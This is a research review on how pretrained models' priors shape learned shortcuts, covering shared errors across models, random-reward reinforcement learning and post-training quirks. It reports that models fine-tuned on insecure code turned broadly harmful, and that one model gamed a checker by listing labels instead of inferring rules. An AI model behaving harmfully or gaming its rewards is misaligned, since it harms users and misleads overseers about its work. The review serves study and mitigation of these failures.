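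The average for CommonCrawl-2.5B combines very different scores. Two small models scored 70.8% and 69.2%, while three larger ones scored between 26.8% and 55.6%. Part of the gap between datasets may therefore come from differences in the sizes of the models trained on them.

Comparing models trained on DataComp-1B, which is filtered, with models trained on CommonPool-1B comes closer to a direct test of filtering. The two sets of models tied on UrbanCars. On CelebA, the DataComp-1B models had much higher worst-group accuracy, averaging 81.1% against 52.7% for the CommonPool-1B models. But the CommonPool-1B models were also much worse at recognising objects in general, so this difference is not specific to shortcuts.

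Some of the correlation between dataset size and UrbanCars accuracy may reflect whether models can identify a car at all. On unfiltered CommonPool data, accuracy rose from 21.2% with 13 million images to 40.7% with 128 million and 62.0% with 1 billion, then fell slightly to 60.8% with 12.8 billion. The models trained on the smallest set scored only 3.8% on ImageNet, so they had hardly learned to recognise anything.

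Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about model size, finding that larger CLIP models were more robust, and also found that more data did not help. The two surveys include many of the same models, so the choice of test must explain much of the disagreement. CounterAnimal requires a model to distinguish similar species, which larger models do well, whereas UrbanCars has two broad categories and two shortcuts. A ranking of pretrained models by robustness to one shortcut may not hold for another. In both surveys, models trained on some filtered datasets were more robust, but neither survey shows which aspect of the filtering helps.

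### Errors that different models share

Looking for disagreement among pretrained models can reveal a bad shortcut only if the models make different mistakes. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 image models on pictures with and without features that often accompany each class. The loss of accuracy without those features varied greatly between classes, but different models tended to lose accuracy on the same ones. The average correlation between two models' losses across classes was 0.69.

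Language models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measured how often they chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
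| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture agreed more. But accurate models tended to share errors even when their developers and architectures differed. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

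A shared prior is one likely explanation. Developers train their models on much of the same web text, so the models may learn the same associations and give the same answer when they are uncertain. Pretraining would then reduce the variation between models, but their shared answer could still be wrong.

The questions could also produce some of the agreement. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than random guessing predicts. And if the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right one and appear to share an error, which would be most common among the best models. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that different language models' responses resembled each other much more than different people's did, even on creative tasks, which have no answer key.

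Whatever its cause, shared error makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Let $r$ be the share of questions that two models both get right, $w$ the share they both get wrong, and $q$ the chance that they choose the same answer when both are wrong. When they agree, the probability that they are right is

$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{r}{r+wq}$$

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and random, both are right on 49% of questions ($r=0.49$), both are wrong on 9% ($w=0.09$), and they give the same wrong answer on a third of those ($q=1/3$). They then agree on 52% of questions, and 94% of the shared answers are right. If they instead tend to fail on the same questions, so that $r=0.6$ and $w=0.2$, and $q=0.6$, as on Helm, they agree on 72% of questions, but only 83% of the shared answers are right.

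The same problem affects developers who use one language model to grade another. Kim and colleagues used a strong model's answers as the answer key and found that this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because any mistake a weaker model shared with the strong one counted as correct. The effect was often larger when both models came from the same company.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random and independent, the figure would have been $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so the simulation does not show how many were rejected because the models made the same mistake. But an applicant whom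 the models misjudge in the same way would benefit much less than expected from applying to a second employer that uses a different model.

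## Case reports from the post-training of language models

Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant through fine-tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning. The examples cover a tiny share of the requests users will later make, so the model's behaviour on the rest depends on which rule it learned from the examples. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that post-training data demonstrate a behaviour but rarely show where it should stop. For instance, a collection of refused requests about weapons fits both a rule against helping with violence and a rule against discussing weapons at all.

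Rewards can also underspecify a task. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a benchmark on which models had to infer a logical rule from examples. The reward program checked only whether the rule gave the right labels. A model could therefore earn full reward by listing each example's label instead of stating a general rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

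Much of the evidence about how large models resolve such choices comes from case reports. Researchers notice a strange result after post-training one model, then try the same procedure on others. If the results differ, something about the starting models must matter. But as in the surveys, the models differ in many ways, and few developers publish their pretraining data. A case report can therefore rarely identify which documents were responsible. Tice and colleagues could attribute the differences between their models to text about AI because they varied only that text.

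### Insecure code and harmful answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then also gave toxic and other harmful answers to general questions. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and it did not appear when the examples contained secure code, or insecure code framed as educational.

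The training data fit at least two rules: a narrow one, to write insecure code when asked for code, and a broad one, to behave harmfully whatever the request. No example shows how to respond to a message such as "I am bored", so nothing in the data contradicts the broad rule. The educational control shows that the data still partly determine which rule the model learns, since its code was equally insecure but the framing gave a harmless reason for writing it.

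The broad rule rarely governs all of a model's behavior. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model on bad medical advice and tested it on eight general questions from Betley and colleagues. Only 4.48% of its answers were both coherent and misaligned. In a broader test on 2,000 prompts from real users, four models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 27.7 out of 100 for harmfulness, compared with 49.9 for the same models without fine-tuning when a system prompt told them to be evil.

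Pretrained models may nevertheless favour the broad rule because it is easier to learn. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, who found that training reaches the broad solution more efficiently than the narrow one and that the broad solution is more stable, which in the theory section's terms means it has a lower penalty.

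Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this preference by varying the learning rate during training. According to the conference abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced a clearly better-behaved model at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, a lower training loss went with more misalignment on unrelated questions. They tested the schedules on only one model and one dataset, but the result fits Soligo and colleagues' finding, because changing the learning rate did not lead the model to the narrow rule.

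### Predicting which answers will be harmful

After harmful fine-tuning, a model may answer one unrelated question harmfully and another normally. To test whether this difference was predictable from the starting model, Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's internal activations on each test question before the fine-tuning. They fitted a linear model to predict each question's later harmlessness score, averaged over 50 or 100 answers. On held-out questions, the predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variance in scores. Activations from the original pretrained model predicted the scores about as well as those from the instruction-trained version.

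This suggests that the prior explains part of the outcome, but the measure compares questions within one model, and some questions leave more room for a harmful answer than others. Activations could predict scores by encoding that property of the question, even if another pretrained model would have produced the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues also compared the scores of the pretrained and fine-tuned models directly and found an average correlation across questions of only about 0.3. They add that if the prior determined everything, fine-tuning one model on different harmful datasets would produce nearly the same scores each time, and it did not.

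Li and colleagues used a simpler predictor, the distance between a test prompt and the average fine-tuning prompt in the starting model's activations. Prompts closer to the fine-tuning data received more harmful answers after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These figures overstate how well distance predicts a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation. For three of the four datasets, open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to the fine-tuning data, which could explain some of the pattern. For insecure code, they found no strong link between open-endedness and distance.

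Li and colleagues use this result to dispute a popular explanation of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning makes the model adopt an evil persona. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, express the persona account as a formula for the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_p P(y\mid x,p)\,P(p\mid x)$$

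Here $p$ ranges over the personas the model can imitate. If every fine-tuning example reads like the work of a malicious programmer, fine-tuning raises the probability of that persona on all prompts, including those unrelated to code. The educational framing would instead raise the probability of a teacher persona.

Li and colleagues argue that if fine-tuning causes a general change of persona, the model's harmfulness should not depend on a prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data. When they prompted models to be evil, they found no consistent relation between distance and harmfulness. Their argument counts against the simplest version of the persona account. But the formula allows the persona's probability to depend on the prompt, so fine-tuning could raise it most for prompts that resemble the training data. The two accounts would then predict nearly the same pattern.

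The large effect of the fine-tuning data is stronger evidence against a single evil persona. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code without changing its content, and misalignment was on average 52.5% lower in the code format. They also extracted the direction in the activations that best separated misaligned answers from normal ones. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, but the insecure-code direction was almost unrelated to the medical one. Removing the medical direction from the OLMo model reduced its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction increased it to 15.28%.

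Even superficial features of the data can affect the result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost immediately. Most of the apparent recovery came from a difference in response length between the good and bad examples. When the responses were similar in length, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

### Rewards decided by a coin toss

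Random rewards provide a purer test of what the starting model contributes, because they contain no information about which answers are right. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model typically produces a group of $G$ answers to each problem, and a checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, GRPO, then compares each reward with the rest of its group:

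$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If a coin toss decides each reward, right and wrong answers both have an average $A_i$ of zero.

Gupta and Joshi describe the general case. Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at a rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at a rate $\rho^-$, with errors otherwise random. The useful part of the signal is then proportional to

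$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

If rewards are assigned by coin toss, $J$ is 0, so the model should learn nothing. Yet Shao and colleagues (2025) reported that random rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test. Chen, Li and colleagues write in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) that several other model families had no comparable gains and that base Llama models reliably got worse. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it.

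Differences between starting models also appear when rewards are only partly random. Gupta and Joshi summarise experiments by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards for a share of the training questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that level ($J = 0.4$).

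### Amplified habits and clipping

Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping makes random rewards amplify what a model already tends to do. Clipping limits how much one update can change the probability of a token, usually to 20% of its previous value. A token with a probability of 50% can gain 10 percentage points, but one with a probability of 1% can gain only 0.2. Random updates would therefore favour the model's usual way of solving problems, which helps if that way works well.

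Chen and colleagues found evidence against clipping as the cause. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping and could decline with it. They also calculated that, at their settings, the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

Clipping made the model's answers less varied, as the amplification account predicts, but not reliably more accurate. Without clipping, the answers became more varied and accuracy could still rise. So random rewards may bring out existing abilities, but probably not simply by making the most common answers more common.

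### Memorised test problems

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, argue that random and even incorrect rewards lead Qwen2.5-Math-7B to retrieve answers it memorised in pretraining. They gave models part of a test problem and checked whether the models could supply the rest of the problem and its answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed signs of memorisation, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2 did not.

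As training with incorrect rewards continued, Qwen assigned higher probabilities to the right answers on MATH-500 but lower probabilities to the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo assigned lower probabilities to both. Yan and colleagues traced the retrieval of these answers mainly to Qwen's layers 18 to 20. By strengthening or weakening particular neurons there, they could raise or lower its accuracy on the problems it seemed to have memorised.

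Yan and colleagues used LiveMathBench as a test free of leaked problems, and accuracy on it improved only slightly. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so they suspect that it had learned to lay out its solutions better.

Unlike the others, this explanation identifies specific pretraining data, but Yan and colleagues inferred that the problems were in the data from the model's behaviour and did not search for them. Memorisation accounts well for the difference between Qwen and Llama on MATH-500, but it cannot explain every gain from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found large gains on newly generated arithmetic problems.

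### Model strength and the stage of pretraining

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong. Random rewards improved a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been trained on a stronger model's answers, but did not produce similar gains in the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They present this as evidence against memorisation, but note signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the Llama base model and the model that supplied the answers. Yan and colleagues found no memorisation in the base model, so the comparison does not settle whether memorisation explains the gains.

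Their mathematical argument has a gap too. If $n$ of a model's $G$ answers are right, correct rewards would favour the right answers by a total of $n(G-n)/G$. Chen and colleagues define the damage $\Delta$ as the part of this total that random rewards fail to provide, and show that on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the average damage is 4 if 8 are right and 1.75 if 14 are right. But the average damage equals the entire original signal at any accuracy, and it is as small with 2 right answers as with 14. The formula can help explain why a very accurate model changes less erratically under random rewards, but not why it gets better. Chen and colleagues add that in stronger models, less of the damage comes from rewarding wrong answers, but this changes only the composition of the damage.

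Mao and colleagues tested the strength account more directly with two checkpoints of the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. One came from the end of ordinary pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, and the other from 5 billion tokens later, early in midtraining, when the data had become more task-focused. They had each checkpoint generate a set of answers to arithmetic problems, then trained both checkpoints on each set with identical random rewards. Each row of the table summarises 16 runs.

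| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early midtraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early midtraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The midtrained checkpoint gained more from exactly the same answers and rewards, so the difference must come from something in the weights rather than from the number of right answers that happened to earn a reward.

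With the usual procedure, in which a model trains on its own new answers, Mao and colleagues found that the effect of rewards differed across three stages of training. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Early in midtraining, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points.

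That last average came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across 12 midtraining checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points at only three of them. So the training seed still had a large effect. A model that starts at 13.5% can also lose at most 13.5 points but gain far more, so a few lucky runs can make the average positive even if random rewards don't consistently push the model towards right answers.

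In these runs, models may partly be learning how to approach and present a solution. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. After this training, one midtrained checkpoint's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Neither prompt contained a problem to solve, but the instruction apparently elicited useful habits that random updates could strengthen.

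The OLMo comparison comes closer than most case reports to showing which part of pretraining matters. The two checkpoints share a design and nearly all their training, and the second was trained on only about 0.1% more text. The change of data in midtraining is a plausible cause of the difference between them, though other training settings may have changed too. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of any particular kind of document.

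Memorisation and differences in readiness to learn are compatible explanations. Qwen's gains on MATH-500 may come largely from memorised problems, while OLMo's gains on new arithmetic problems reflect skills it had learned but did not reliably use.

### Shortcuts in the post-training data

Post-training data can also introduce shortcuts. Murray and colleagues give the example of Claude Haiku 4.5, which, when asked whether 5+8=13, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The error depended on how the question was worded. In 20 trials of each wording, the model rejected the true sum every time when asked "Is 2+5=7?" but never when asked "Can 2+5=7?".

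Murray and colleagues built an automated search for such failures. A language model writes prompts that combine a few features, such as technical content or a demand for a one-word answer, and another model scores the replies for a chosen kind of failure. The search then concentrates on the features of the worst cases. It found inappropriate behaviour in every model they tested, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude from late 2025. Because the search looks for failures, its results do not show how often they occur in ordinary use. But most kinds of failure still occurred in tens of percent of replies after Murray and colleagues reworded the prompts, so they were not isolated accidents.

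The developers of Tülu 3, a family of assistants built on Llama 3.1, published its post-training data, so researchers could trace the causes of its behavior. For example, Tülu 3 tended to write unrequested code when a prompt used elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those occurrences come from a single coding dataset.

Tülu 3 learned another shortcut, using a Python algebra package when a problem contained LaTeX, a notation for formulas. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the prompts contained LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets, and about 65% of the answers used the package. Adding LaTeX formatting to other problems, without changing their content, made the model use the package 50% more often. Because Tülu 3 cannot run the package, it invented the output, and its accuracy fell. The behavior persisted after later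 reinforcement learning on mathematics.

The clearest case of underspecification involves about 250 training questions whose false premises the model should reject, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. A model could learn the rule "reject a false premise" from these examples, or the rule "reject the premise of any question in this form". Tülu 3 partly learned the second rule, and wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

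Murray and colleagues then trained new models with different numbers of false-premise questions and similar true-premise questions. Models wrongly rejected fewer true premises when false-premise questions were removed or true-premise questions were added. Every version rejected more than 90% of the false premises, so a test with only false-premise questions would have missed the problem. Llama 3.1 had presumably learned about Franklin in pretraining, but that did not determine when the assistant should use this knowledge. As with the blue square, a few examples that distinguished between the rules had much more influence on this.

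Larger models also learned unintended behaviors. Murray and colleagues compared Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples, and measured three such behaviors, including very short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model learned them most consistently, but all three models showed them strongly, with no clear pattern across sizes. This evidence covers only one model family and three behaviors, and the larger models also had broadly similar post-training after the shared fine-tuning.

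Pretraining had no visible influence on at least one habit. Tülu 3 often ended its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase accompanied such problems in more than 100,000 training examples, and when Murray and colleagues removed it from the data, the retrained models never used it.

### Post-training methods and model size

Shuieh and colleagues at Scale AI compared post-training methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using nine datasets with planted shortcuts. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers, while DPO and KTO also train it to avoid bad ones. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the three model sizes, as the share of examples with the shortcut rises from 10% to 90%.

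| Planted pattern | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage: the preferred reply is always "no answer" | 46.5 to 10.8 | 30.9 to 28.4 | 30.7 to 20.0 |
| Mathematics: good answers contain certain common words | 55.1 to 56.7 | 77.5 to 78.1 | 80.2 to 80.7 |
| Mathematics: right answers are all between 1 and 5 | 53.8 to 64.3 | 78.7 to 77.9 | 80.0 to 75.1 |

The stable scores in the second row are weak evidence of robustness, because a model could learn to include the words "the", "number" and "in" and still get every problem right. The first row is a harder test because the shortcut produces wrong answers to ordinary questions. Supervised fine-tuning lost most of its accuracy on that test, even though 10% of the examples did not follow the pattern.

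Larger models were not consistently more robust in that test. Under supervised fine-tuning, the largest model fell from 47.2% to 7.0% and the smallest from 44.2% to 12.2%. Under KTO, the largest model lost only 3 points, while the middle one fell from 29.7% to 6.9%. Shuieh and colleagues say that larger models may be more robust overall but call the evidence inconclusive.

### Removing a shortcut without naming it

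Most remedies require a developer to know what the shortcut is. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose GRASP, a method that tries to find the shortcut from the fine-tuning itself. They assume that an unwanted influence, such as a malicious persona, pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while a varied task pushes them in directions that differ between examples. If so, the largest single component of the weight change after fine-tuning should come mostly from the unwanted influence.

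GRASP first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way with LoRA. For each weight matrix, it finds the main direction of change, which two vectors $u$ and $v$ describe. It then discards the fine-tuned weights and starts again, removing that direction from each new gradient $g$:

$$g\leftarrow g-\langle g,\,uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top$$

GRASP prevents fine-tuning from adding to the pretrained model's use of the unwanted feature, but leaves the existing use in place. Other methods delete the feature from the model's activations.

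In a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on insecure code, GRASP eliminated the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the coding task. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on politically right-leaning financial advice from Reddit. Ordinary fine-tuning shifted the model's answers on unrelated political topics to the right. GRASP more than halved this shift while improving the financial advice.

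The method depends on the unwanted influence being stronger and more uniform than the task's. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this is likely when the pretrained model assigns a low probability to the two occurring together, because improbable examples produce large gradients. The condition fails for the red squares from the theory section. If the weights for shape and colour both start at zero, every update raises them equally, so the main direction of change is $(1,1)$, and blocking it would stop the model from learning anything. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the direction before removing it, but the developer still has to decide whether it represents the shortcut or the task.
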